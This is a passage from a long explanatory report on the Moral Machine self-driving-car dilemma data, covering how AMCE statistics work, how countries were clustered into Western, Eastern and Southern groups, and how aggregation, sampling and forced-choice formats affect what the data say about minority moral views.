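# Cultural Clusters in Moral Machine Data and What Aggregation Does to Minority Moral Views

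## The Moral Machine data and the problem of one rule for many people

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and somebody has to die. A team centred on the MIT Media Lab launched it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million choices made by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

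Those choices conflict, and a car can only do one thing. Building a decision rule from them requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision or decision rule. Majority voting and averaging everyone's preferences are both aggregation rules. How much say a person with an unusual moral view has depends on which procedure the designers pick. It also depends on who disagrees with whom, and how regularly, which is harder to see in the headline results.

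### The platform

Visitors to the Moral Machine site saw two pictures showing possible outcomes of the same crash and clicked on the one they preferred. In one published example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors had no third option and were told exactly who would die in each outcome. A button opened a written description for people who could not make out the figures. The site was in English at first, and the team added nine more languages, including Arabic and Spanish, between November 2016 and March 2017.

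A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. One was fully random, and the other twelve covered six contrasts between characters, with two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, social status, fitness and gender. The software matched the two sides closely. For example, a female doctor faced a male doctor, and a boy faced a man or an old man. Both sides had the same number of characters, between one and five, except in the dilemmas about number, where both sides had the same group and one side had up to four extra characters.

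Every dilemma also varied three situational features at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was in the car, and whether the pedestrians had a green or a red signal. These features and the six contrasts between characters make up the experiment's nine trade-offs. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues count about 1.42 million possible line-ups, which the three situational features multiply by 18 to give roughly 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice.

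About 2.3 million people took part, averaging about 17 choices each, or a little more than one session. They volunteered, so they are not a random sample of any country. In October 2016 the team added an optional survey on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 people completed it.

### How to read an AMCE

The team summarised the choices with a statistic from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between bundles of randomly varied features. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an attribute is the probability of sparing characters who have it minus the probability of sparing characters who lack it, averaged over everything else in the scenario. For age, the published figure is

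AMCE = P(spared | younger side) − P(spared | older side) = 0.49.

The difference of 0.49 means that about 74.5% of the choices favoured the young and 25.5% favoured the old, not that 49% favoured the young. In every age dilemma, the visitor spared either a younger group or an older one, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Since they differ by 0.49, the probability of sparing the young is (1 + 0.49)/2 = 0.745, and the probability of sparing the old is 0.255.

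The conversion works only because of the pairing. Late in the project the team added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, then kept them out of the main results. Suppose half the age dilemmas had been like these. A young group facing another young group survives half the time regardless of what people think about age, so the survival rate of the young would fall to the midpoint of 0.745 and 0.5, and that of the old would rise by the same amount. The AMCE would drop to about 0.245 even though no visitor had changed their mind. An AMCE therefore depends on the mix of dilemmas as well as the people who answered them.

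The AMCE is also calculated from choices, so it doesn't show how many people hold each view. Suppose there are two populations of 1,000. In the first, everyone spares the young unless some circumstance counts against them, such as a red signal, and that circumstance appears in 25.5% of the age dilemmas. In the second, 745 people always spare the young and 255 always spare the old. Both populations produce an AMCE of 0.49. A car could satisfy everyone in the first population, because they all agree, but in the second any choice in an age dilemma goes against one group's preference. A typical visitor answered only two or three dilemmas built around age, so finding out which population the real one resembles would require a model of individual preferences fitted across all their answers.

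### The global results

All nine global AMCEs are positive when the favoured side comes first. In descending order of size they are:

| Order | Trade-off, favoured side first | What the dilemmas set against each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans over pets | Human characters against dogs and cats |
| 2 | More lives over fewer | A group against the same group plus one to four others |
| 3 | Young over old | Children, adults and elderly people, the younger against the older |
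| 4 | Lawful over unlawful | Pedestrians crossing on green against pedestrians crossing on red |
| 5 | Higher over lower status | Executives against homeless people |
| 6 | Fit over less fit | Athletes, ordinary adults and large people, the fitter against the less fit |
| 7 | Women over men | Female characters against their male counterparts |
| 8 | Pedestrians over passengers | People on the crossing against people in the car |
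| 9 | Inaction over action | Staying on course against swerving |

Age, in third place, has a score of 0.49, while inaction, in last place, has a score of 0.06, which is a split of 53% to 47%. Lawfulness and status, in fourth and fifth place, are probably close to tied, since they swap positions between some of the team's charts.

The directions of the effects stayed the same when Awad and colleagues compared desktop with mobile users, or kept only each visitor's first complete session. A simplified replication in *life and death decisions* varied one feature at a time, and its results closely matched the global effects. This eases the worry that the original pictures confused people by changing several attributes at once.

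More surprisingly, groups rarely reverse a preference. When the team split the survey takers into older and younger, richer and poorer, religious and not religious, and so on, every subgroup leaned the same way on all nine trade-offs. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026), a study of language models, found a similar pattern across countries on the three trade-offs it checked. In all 130 countries with enough respondents to analyse, the average favoured saving more lives, younger people and people of higher status. Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, at 0.374, which means that about 69% of Japanese choices still spared the larger group.

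### One answer per dilemma

Even if every country and subgroup leans the same way, there are still differences to aggregate, because a dilemma usually bundles several trade-offs and people who agree on the direction of each can weigh them differently.

A preference vector is a list of weights, one per feature of an outcome, that predicts which of two outcomes a person or group prefers. Suppose one group gives youth a weight of 3 and lawfulness a weight of 2, and another gives youth 2 and lawfulness 3. Both favour the young over the old and the lawful over the unlawful. But if the choice is between a boy crossing on red and an old man crossing on green, the first group would spare the boy and the second the old man. This is a contested case, a dilemma on which two groups prefer different outcomes.

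If the first group has 60 of 100 voters, a majority vote spares the boy. Averaging the weights spares him too, because youth comes out at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 and lawfulness at 2.4. The result is the same every time this dilemma comes up, so the second group loses every contested case despite making up 40% of the voters. The same would be true if it had 49 voters or five.

Losing a vote is an ordinary part of deciding things together, and if different people lose each time, most of them can expect to win on other occasions. It becomes a problem when the same group, a persistent minority, disagrees with the majority and loses every time. The 255 people who always spare the old are a persistent minority on questions of age.

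People who hold the minority view on one of the nine trade-offs are not guaranteed to get their way on another. A rule that follows the larger share of choices on each trade-off would spare the young in every dilemma where only age differs, although 74.5% of choices did so. On swerving, where choices split 53% to 47%, the more common choice would decide every case. Someone who held the less common view on all nine trade-offs would lose on every one, including those where nearly half of all choices agreed with them.

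Even the global AMCEs result from an aggregation rule. They pool the choices without reweighting them, so countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Germany, count for more than countries with few.

### What the authors claimed for the data

Awad and colleagues argued that manufacturers and policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of what the public prefers, because people will not buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find their ethical rules repugnant. They did not propose that cars should follow the averages. They called the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young building blocks for discussion, even if policymakers ended up rejecting them. In the supplement, they added that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

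"The Moral Machine Experiment" compares its results mainly with rules that a German government commission on automated driving proposed in 2017. One rule puts human life above animal life, which matches the choices people made on the site. Another prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. The paper accepts that policymakers may keep this prohibition, but warns that a government that does so will have to explain its reasons and face a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

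"The Moral Machine Experiment" calls individual variations "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers", because the six survey characteristics had only small effects and no subgroup reversed a preference. This is good evidence about the averages of demographic groups, but it cannot rule out a persistent minority spread across those groups. If the 255 people who always spare the old were spread evenly among men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular people, every subgroup would have the same AMCE of 0.49, and the survey would not show that the same people lost every time.

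Other researchers have since used the pooled average as a yardstick. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) rates language models by the distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the nine from the human data as a whole:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where m stands for the model's values and h for the human ones. On this measure a model that reproduced Japan's preferences exactly would come out as less aligned with human judgment than one that reproduced the world average, although the average need not describe the people of any actual country. Ng and Kasneci compare models with figures for individual countries instead, and treat those as descriptions of how people chose, with no claim that a machine ought to choose likewise. They also caution that a country's average may reflect its existing power structures more than any informed consensus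 among its people.

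## Sorting countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters

Countries that share a region, a religion or a history may also weigh the nine trade-offs alike. To find out, Awad and colleagues sorted countries into clusters with similar values for the nine standardized AMCEs. They found three clusters, then named them Western, Eastern and Southern. The sorting used people's choices and no information about each country's location, languages or beliefs.

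### Building the clusters

The team used IP addresses to work out which country each visitor was in, so a French tourist who visited the site from Thailand counts towards Thailand. It kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated nine AMCEs for each. The country samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people.

With 101 people the figures are rough. At about 17 choices each, two or three of them about age, such a sample contains about 260 age dilemmas. If the true split is 74.5% to 25.5%, the standard error of the age AMCE, the typical size of its chance error, is

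2 × √(0.745 × 0.255 / 260) ≈ 0.05.

That chance error is large relative to the differences between countries, since most countries' age AMCEs lie within about 0.1 of their average. It is negligible in a country with hundreds of thousands of respondents, but the clustering gave countries equal weight regardless of sample size.

The next step was to standardize the AMCEs. For each trade-off, Awad and colleagues converted a country's AMCE, x, into a z-score:

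z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average of the 130 countries and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. A country with a z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average country. Standardizing gives every trade-off the same influence on the clusters. Countries differ much more on humans against pets than on swerving against staying on course, but after this step a one-point gap in z-scores counts the same on both.

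The team then measured how far apart any two countries, a and b, are on all nine scores together, using Euclidean (straight-line) distance:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²].

This formula treats the nine scores as independent, but some of them overlap. The correlation between a country's preference for saving more lives and its preference for saving the young is 0.65, so two countries that differ on one usually differ on the other, and the distance partly counts the same difference twice.

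Finally, the team grouped the countries using Ward's method, which starts with each country as its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Each step merges the pair that least increases the total spread within clusters, measured as the sum of squared distances between countries and their cluster's average.

A small invented example shows how it works. Take four countries and only two trade-offs:

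| Country | z-score, young over old | z-score, higher over lower status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| D | −1.2 | −0.4 |

A and B are the closest pair, at √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so they merge first. C and D are 0.98 apart, B and C are 1.5 apart, and A and C are 2.0 apart. To decide on the next merge, we need the distance between the new cluster AB and each remaining country. For C, Ward's formula gives

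d(AB, C) = √[⅔ × d(A, C)² + ⅔ × d(B, C)² − ⅓ × d(A, B)²]
= √[⅔ × 4 + ⅔ × 2.25 − ⅓ × 0.25] ≈ 2.02.

The fractions depend on how many countries each cluster contains. By the same formula, D is 2.53 from AB. C and D are much closer to each other than either is to AB, so they merge next, which leaves two clusters, AB and CD. One more merge would put all four countries in one cluster.

With 130 countries, 127 merges leave three clusters, and two more would leave one. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram. Ward's method does not fix the number of clusters at three, since an analyst can cut the tree at any level to get more or fewer. Awad and colleagues describe the three clusters as the major ones at the top of the tree, and for one check they cut the same tree into nine.

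### Who is in each cluster

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, whether mainly Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox. Awad and colleagues identify two sub-clusters within it that they say make intuitive sense, one of Protestant and Scandinavian countries and one of English-speaking and Commonwealth countries. When they cut the tree into nine groups, one group included Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and another included the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland and New Zealand. The second group also includes Vietnam and Tunisia, which are therefore part of the Western cluster, because the nine groups are subdivisions of the three clusters.

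The Eastern cluster consists mostly of countries with a Confucian or Islamic tradition. One of its groups includes Japan, China, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Another includes Pakistan, Iran, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, along with India, Nepal, Armenia and Macedonia.

The Southern cluster has the least precise label. Its core is Latin America, including Argentina, Colombia, Peru and Mexico, but it also contains France. Awad and colleagues explain this by grouping France with its overseas territories and places once under French leadership. That explanation fits New Caledonia, Réunion, Algeria and Morocco, but not the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia or Mongolia, which share one of the nine groups with France.

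"The Moral Machine Experiment" describes the Latin American countries as "cleanly separated in their own sub-cluster", but the separation is less clean when the countries are divided into nine groups. Brazil is in a group with Poland, Russia and Ukraine. The Dominican Republic is with France, and the mainly Latin American group includes Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines. Spain is outside the Southern cluster, in a group with Italy, Portugal and Greece. Kenya forms a group by itself.

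Oddities like these are to be expected because the countries were grouped only by similarity on nine scores. The cluster names are therefore a poor guide to any particular country. A designer who assigned a "Southern" rule by geography would leave out Hungary, and would include the countries most similar to Brazil only if they were in Latin America.

### How the clusters differ

The clusters differ most clearly on age and status. Eastern countries have the weakest preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status, and Southern countries have the strongest. Southern countries also have a stronger preference than the others for sparing women and the fit, and a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The Western cluster is less distinctive, though its countries lean more towards inaction than the others do.

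The clusters barely differ in their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and lawful over unlawful pedestrians. Individual countries differ considerably on lawfulness, from about 0.25 to about 0.45, but this variation is within clusters rather than between them. A designer who knew only a country's cluster could therefore infer almost nothing about its view of jaywalkers.

A cluster's profile averages its countries' z-scores, and Luxembourg counts as much as Germany. The profile therefore describes a typical country in the cluster rather than a typical person.

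### What a standardized score hides

On a chart of z-scores, the Eastern cluster scores below zero for sparing the young and the Southern cluster scores above zero. Zero represents the average country, which strongly favours the young, so the Eastern cluster's negative score means a weaker preference for the young than average, not a preference for the old.

Suppose the average country had an age AMCE of 0.50 and the standard deviation were 0.05. A country with an AMCE of 0.42 would get a z-score of −1.6 and look like an outlier on the chart. But an AMCE of 0.42 still means that 71% of the choices made there would spare the young.

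Awad and colleagues also plot the countries' AMCEs before standardizing them. The approximate ranges below come from those plots, except that the lower end for number of lives is the value Ng and Kasneci reported for Japan.

| Trade-off, favoured side first | Range of country AMCEs | Share of choices for the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.37 to 0.6 | 69% to 80% |
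| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fit over less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Inaction over action | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

The countries at the two extremes differ by only about ten percentage points on age and about five on inaction. Yet standardizing gives the five-point gap on inaction as much weight in the clustering as the twenty-point gap on humans versus pets.

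In the last three rows, the range reaches down to about zero, so a low z-score on these trade-offs can mean that a country is close to indifferent, and perhaps that it leans slightly the other way. Awad and colleagues say that people in "nearly all" countries preferred to spare women, so there may be a few exceptions.

For the strong preferences, though, the clusters all lean the same way, so they disagree only when a dilemma sets one of these preferences against another, such as a choice between saving one child and saving two old men. How often a whole cluster is outvoted in such cases depends on who votes and how many votes each country gets.

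### How well the clustering holds up

Awad and colleagues ran several checks on the clusters, including one concerning language. France and several former French territories ended up close together, and many people there may have used the French version of the site. If a French description of a dilemma made one outcome sound worse, people in these countries would give similar answers for a reason unrelated to their morals.

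To test this, the team dropped every response where the visitor had opened the written description, recalculated the countries' AMCEs, and rebuilt the tree. The same three clusters appeared, with small changes that, according to the supplement, were mainly among the French-related countries, where the team had already suspected a language effect. Wording therefore can't explain the three clusters, but it may have influenced which countries sit next to France. Spain's placement in a different cluster from most of Spanish-speaking America is also evidence against language as a general explanation.

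The team also compared Ward's method with complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their two most distant members, and average linkage, which uses the average distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster. They also tried K-means, which starts from a chosen number of clusters and moves countries between them until each is in the cluster whose average is nearest.

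They graded the results with two indices. The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, and a higher score means tighter, better separated clusters. The silhouette index works country by country:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the country's average distance from the members of its own cluster and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. A country with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 0.5. One that is closer to the neighbouring cluster than to its own gets a negative score. The index for the whole clustering is the average over all countries.

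On the Calinski–Harabasz index, Ward's method scored higher than complete and average linkage for any number of clusters below 20, but K-means scored higher still. On the silhouette index, average linkage scored best below ten clusters, and Ward's method scored best only with more. Ward's method was therefore not the best on either index at three clusters, the number used for the paper's main result.

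Awad and colleagues chose Ward's method anyway, judging its fit relatively strong overall. Preferring a tree to K-means was reasonable, since a tree also shows the groups inside each cluster. But the Calinski–Harabasz result is weaker support than it looks, because Ward's method and K-means both keep the spread inside clusters small, which is half of what the index measures. Good scores on the two indices also don't show that another method would group the same countries together, since the indices only measure how compact the clusters are.

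The team also compared its groups with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which sorts countries into nine cultural groups such as Confucian, Protestant and Latin American. For this they cut the tree into nine and calculated two scores:

- **Purity** is the share of countries that belong to the most common cultural group in their part of the tree. It came to 0.59.
- **Maximum matching** pairs each of the nine groups with a different cultural group, in whatever way gives the most overlap, and counts the countries that match. It came to 0.54.

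Both scores were far above those from 1,000 random assignments of countries to groups, which is good evidence that people's choices on the site carry information about culture. But random assignment is easy to beat, and a purity of 0.59 means that about four in ten countries are in a group where another culture is the most common. The comparison also tested the nine smaller groups, so it supports the three large clusters only indirectly.

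As further validation, Awad and colleagues note that countries in the same cluster generally have more strongly correlated scores. This adds little, because they grouped the countries by how similar their scores were.

A more useful test would have been to draw new samples from each country's visitors, rebuild the tree many times, and count how often each country changed cluster. The supplement doesn't include one. Countries with hundreds of thousands of respondents would hardly move. For those with little more than 100, chance errors of around 0.05 on the age AMCE could be enough to move a country near a boundary into another cluster, which may explain some of the unexpected members. Larger samples wouldn't solve the separate problem of whether a country's visitors resemble its population.

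### What goes along with the differences

Awad and colleagues compared the differences between countries with a range of social and economic measures. If the differences were mostly noise, they shouldn't correlate with these measures. The comparison used Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings that equals 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

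| Country measure | Moral Machine measure | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Preference for more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Preference for the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Preference for the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Preference for the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Preference for higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Preference for women | 0.29 | 104 |
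| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States on the nine trade-offs | 0.49 | 72 |

The individualism scores come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who based them largely on surveys of IBM employees. In countries that score high, people think of themselves more as individuals than as members of a group. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in these countries care more about each additional life, and that people in collectivist countries respect the old more, which would weaken their preference for sparing the young. They say this split could be an obstacle to any universal rule, since the preferences for sparing more people and for sparing the young are arguably the two that matter most for policy.

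The rule-of-law measure comes from the World Bank and covers areas such as the courts, the police and contract enforcement. A rise of one standard deviation goes with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in sparing people who cross legally. A proposed explanation is that people who are used to seeing rules broken without punishment are more forgiving of jaywalkers. People also favour high-status characters less where the rule of law is stronger (ρ = −0.30).

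The team compared each country's moral distance from the United States, based on the nine trade-offs, with its cultural distance, based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The two had a correlation of 0.49, so people in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to make choices more like those of Americans. Cultural distance still predicted moral distance after the team controlled for physical distance, although cultural and physical distance together explained only about 18% of the variation between countries. The analysis measures distance only from the United States, so Japan and Brazil could both be far from it and just as far from each other.

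These correlations are moderate, and they describe countries, so they don't show that an individualistic person within a country is more likely to save the larger group. Awad and colleagues make no causal claims, though they report that the main relationships hold after controlling for several other factors. They treat the correlations as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample.

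That inference is sound against random noise, which wouldn't reproduce a ranking of countries by income or culture. It is less secure against a bias that varies with a country's wealth or inequality. For example, according to the supplement, people of higher status are overrepresented among the visitors, especially in countries with high inequality. Part of the link between inequality and sparing executives could therefore come from wealthier visitors favouring characters like themselves, even if the wider public's views are the same across countries.

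## Checking whether the clusters represent the people they are named for

Calling a cluster "Eastern" or "Southern" suggests that its profile reflects what people in those parts of the world think. These names are fair only if the site's visitors resemble their countries' populations, and if other samples and other dilemmas give similar answers. People must also have been able to express their actual views in the format, and people in a country must agree enough for its average to represent them.

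### Who visited the site

About 70% of the participants were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues suggest that this resembles the online, tech-savvy public that is most interested in self-driving cars and likely to adopt them first, so they treat the sample as representative of that "population of interest". This defence would suit a manufacturer who wants to know its early customers, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a cluster describes a culture. Self-driving cars also affect people outside that public, such as an old man who has never been online but could be hit by one.

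The Moral Machine located visitors by IP address, so migrants count towards the country they live in. This is another reason a country's sample may not represent its culture. The United Arab Emirates is in the Eastern cluster, but most of its residents are foreign nationals, so its scores may largely describe people from elsewhere.

The 103 countries and territories with fewer than 100 respondents are not in any cluster. The site was available in only ten languages, so someone who read only Hindi, Indonesian, Persian or Turkish had to rely on the pictures.

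Ethnic and religious minorities are harder to trace. The survey asked how religious people were, but the analysis doesn't separate one religion from another, and ethnicity isn't among the six traits. The results therefore can't be used to compare, for example, Egypt's Christians with its Muslims. Better questions would have helped only in countries with large samples. In a country with about 100 respondents, a minority that made up a tenth of the sample would be ten people, who together would have answered about 26 age dilemmas. The standard error of their age AMCE would be around 0.17, nearly as large as the gap between the most extreme countries.

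### What reweighting can repair

A standard remedy for a lopsided sample is post-stratification, which gives more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Awad and colleagues tried this for the United States, using 15 million census survey records from 2012 to 2016. They sorted people into 300 cells, one for each combination of six age bands, two genders, five income levels and five education levels. Each respondent's weight was

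weight = cell's share of the census sample / cell's share of the Moral Machine sample.

If older women with a certain income and education make up 2% of the census sample but only 0.5% of the visitors, each of their answers counts four times. Twenty cells, containing less than 4% of the census sample, had no visitors, so the team dropped them.

Reweighting made little difference, except to the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, which is the second weakest of the nine. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order and changed only slightly in size.

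This is reassuring about age, gender, income and education in one country. But the method assumes, for example, that older women who visited the site think like those who didn't, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If people who choose to judge crash dilemmas online have unusual moral views, giving some of them more weight won't correct for that.

Awad and colleagues also point out that the other 129 countries would each need the same analysis. This would be impossible for many of them. About 21% of all visitors completed the survey, so a country with 101 respondents would have around 22 people to spread over 300 cells.

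### Other samples and other dilemmas

The largest follow-up used the same website but different dilemmas. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors answered three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. The analysis included only visitors who had answered all three versions, with at least 200 from each country.

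| Version | How the five are saved | Average share willing to sacrifice one |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverting the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Loop | Diverting it to a track that loops back, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a large person off a bridge into its path | 51% |

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice in Switch, then Loop, then Footbridge, but how willing they were varied a lot between countries. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples than among those with smaller ones. Chance error would produce the opposite pattern.

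The study also gives a reason to be careful with regional labels. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan were, but Asian countries varied widely. The United States is among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones, so research comparing only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

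Some of that variation was correlated with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, relational mobility had a correlation of 0.67 with willingness to sacrifice in Switch. The proposed explanation is that endorsing the sacrifice makes people look untrustworthy, which does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. Among Asian countries alone, the correlation was 0.95, but judging by the published p-values, there were only six of them.

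The study ran its dilemmas on the Moral Machine site, so we can't use the results to measure how much self-selection matters. Of the roughly 20,000 people who completed its survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% were college-educated. They also leaned secular and progressive. The study supports the idea that countries rank moral choices in the same order and differ in degree, but it didn't test age, status or most of the other trade-offs behind the clusters.

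*Small-scale utilitarianism* presented trolley problems to a horticultural population in Nicaragua, whom a website would rarely reach, and found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more. This is a hint that the preference for saving more lives isn't limited to people who spend time online, though the evidence comes from a single population.

*Customer Preferences and Implicit Tradeoffs in Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms* (Pugnetti and Schläpfer, 2018) describes a separate forced-choice survey of Swiss drivers on whether a self-driving car should sacrifice pedestrians or its occupants. The paper came out before the Moral Machine results, so it wasn't an attempt to replicate them. The survey would also be a poor test of the clusters whatever the drivers chose, because the three clusters barely differ on this trade-off.

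### When people can ask for equal treatment

Both the Moral Machine and the Swiss survey made people pick a side. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people don't have to pick one. Their main study recruited 2,352 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom to roughly match each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants answered one question about each of eight of the Moral Machine's nine trade-offs, leaving out humans against pets. About half had to say which group a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

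On the question about gender, 87.7% of the participants who had to pick a side spared the women. Of those who could also ask for equal treatment, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every trade-off except saving more lives over fewer.

Almost everyone offered the third option wanted the car to ignore gender. Yet the forced answers about gender, converted into an AMCE, would give 0.877 − 0.123 = 0.75, which looks like a very strong preference for saving women. A forced choice can therefore hide a view that nearly everyone shares, and a decision rule built from the answers would overrule the majority because the question left out the option they preferred.

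In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The team pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and make it sound much worse.

The wording mattered, though less than this suggests. In a second study, with 843 American participants, Bigman and Gray changed the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. On lawfulness, the majority no longer favored equal treatment, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

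The team also argued that Moral Machine visitors could have expressed indifference. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so someone who thought age shouldn't count could have decided on another basis, and if millions had done so, the age AMCE would have been close to zero. The argument is fair for age, whose AMCE is 0.49, but less convincing for the weaker preferences. We would also expect a small AMCE if most people were trying to ignore a feature and a minority, or a slight bias, shifted the average.

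The reply's best evidence comes from sliders that visitors could adjust after their 13 dilemmas, one for each trade-off, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most of the 585,531 users favoured humans, more lives, the young and the lawful. The midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving against staying on course. It was also the most common for social status, even though the same visitors' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of higher status. The team accepted that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

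Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. The team found the same pattern among only the users who had moved the slider in question, but the starting position could still have influenced their answers.

"Treat them equally" also does not specify what the car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics play no part in the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for killing one person instead of another, but the car still needs a rule for choosing, such as staying on course or picking at random.

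To see which rules people would accept, they gave 102 online participants nine dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two partial options, such as killing the doctor or killing the homeless person, and one impartial rule. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it was staying on course, 67% when it was a random choice and 61% when the car would alternate between the two kinds of victim. The results also varied by characteristic, as they had in the other formats:

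| Characteristic | Most common slider position | Chose to ignore it (843 Americans) | Chose an impartial rule (102 people online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Equal treatment | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | Equal treatment | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | Favours the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The formats agree on gender and status, which most people would rather the car ignored. They differ on age, where fewer people chose impartiality in Paulo and colleagues' study than in Bigman and Gray's. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because their participants had to accept a specific rule, whereas Bigman and Gray's could endorse equal treatment in general. Paulo and colleagues had only 102 participants, so the difference could also partly reflect who took part.

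These results matter for the clusters because age and status are where the clusters differ most. If people everywhere would reject discrimination by status when given the chance, part of what separates the Southern cluster from the Eastern one is a difference in biases that neither wants a car to follow. We don't know that they would, however. Bigman and Gray's main study covered two countries, both in the Western cluster, and the reply pooled the slider results from all countries. (Whether status or sex should count even where people want it to is a separate moral question.)

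### Disagreement inside a country

A cluster average can only stand for a shared view if differences between countries are large compared with differences within them. For single choices, the published figures are enough to make the comparison. In the countries at the two extremes on age, about 70% and 80% of choices favour the young. Suppose we draw two answers to age dilemmas at random:

- Both from the 70% country: they disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.
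- Both from the 80% country: they disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
- One from each country: they disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

Two answers from the same country differ 37% of the time on average, compared with 38% for answers from opposite ends of the world. Knowing where an answer came from is therefore almost no help in predicting it.

The same comparison can be made with variances. If p is the share of choices favouring one side, the total variance of the choices is p(1 − p). The part due to differences between countries can't exceed the square of half the range, which it would reach only if half the countries were at each extreme. For age, that gives at most

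0.05² / (0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 1.3%.

The ceiling is about 2.6% for status and 5% for humans against pets, the trade-off on which countries differ most. The true figures must be lower because most countries are far from the extremes.

However, not all of the remaining variation is disagreement between people, because visitors saw different dilemmas and the same person can choose differently when the circumstances change.

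In the trolley study, by contrast, everyone answered the same questions. In a country at the average for Footbridge, 51% would push the large person, so two randomly chosen participants would disagree half the time. For Switch, they would disagree about 31% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from careless answers, but a 51% to 49% split is hard to describe as a national view. Footbridge isn't one of the Moral Machine's nine trade-offs, which may divide people less evenly.

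### Why similar subgroups don't mean similar people

Awad and colleagues compared survey takers on six traits and found that no subgroup reversed a preference. For age, politics and religiosity, they compared the top and bottom quarters of survey takers. For income, they compared people earning less than $10,000 a year with those earning more than $80,000. For education, they compared people who had a graduate degree with those whose schooling ended at high school or vocational training. They also compared men with women.

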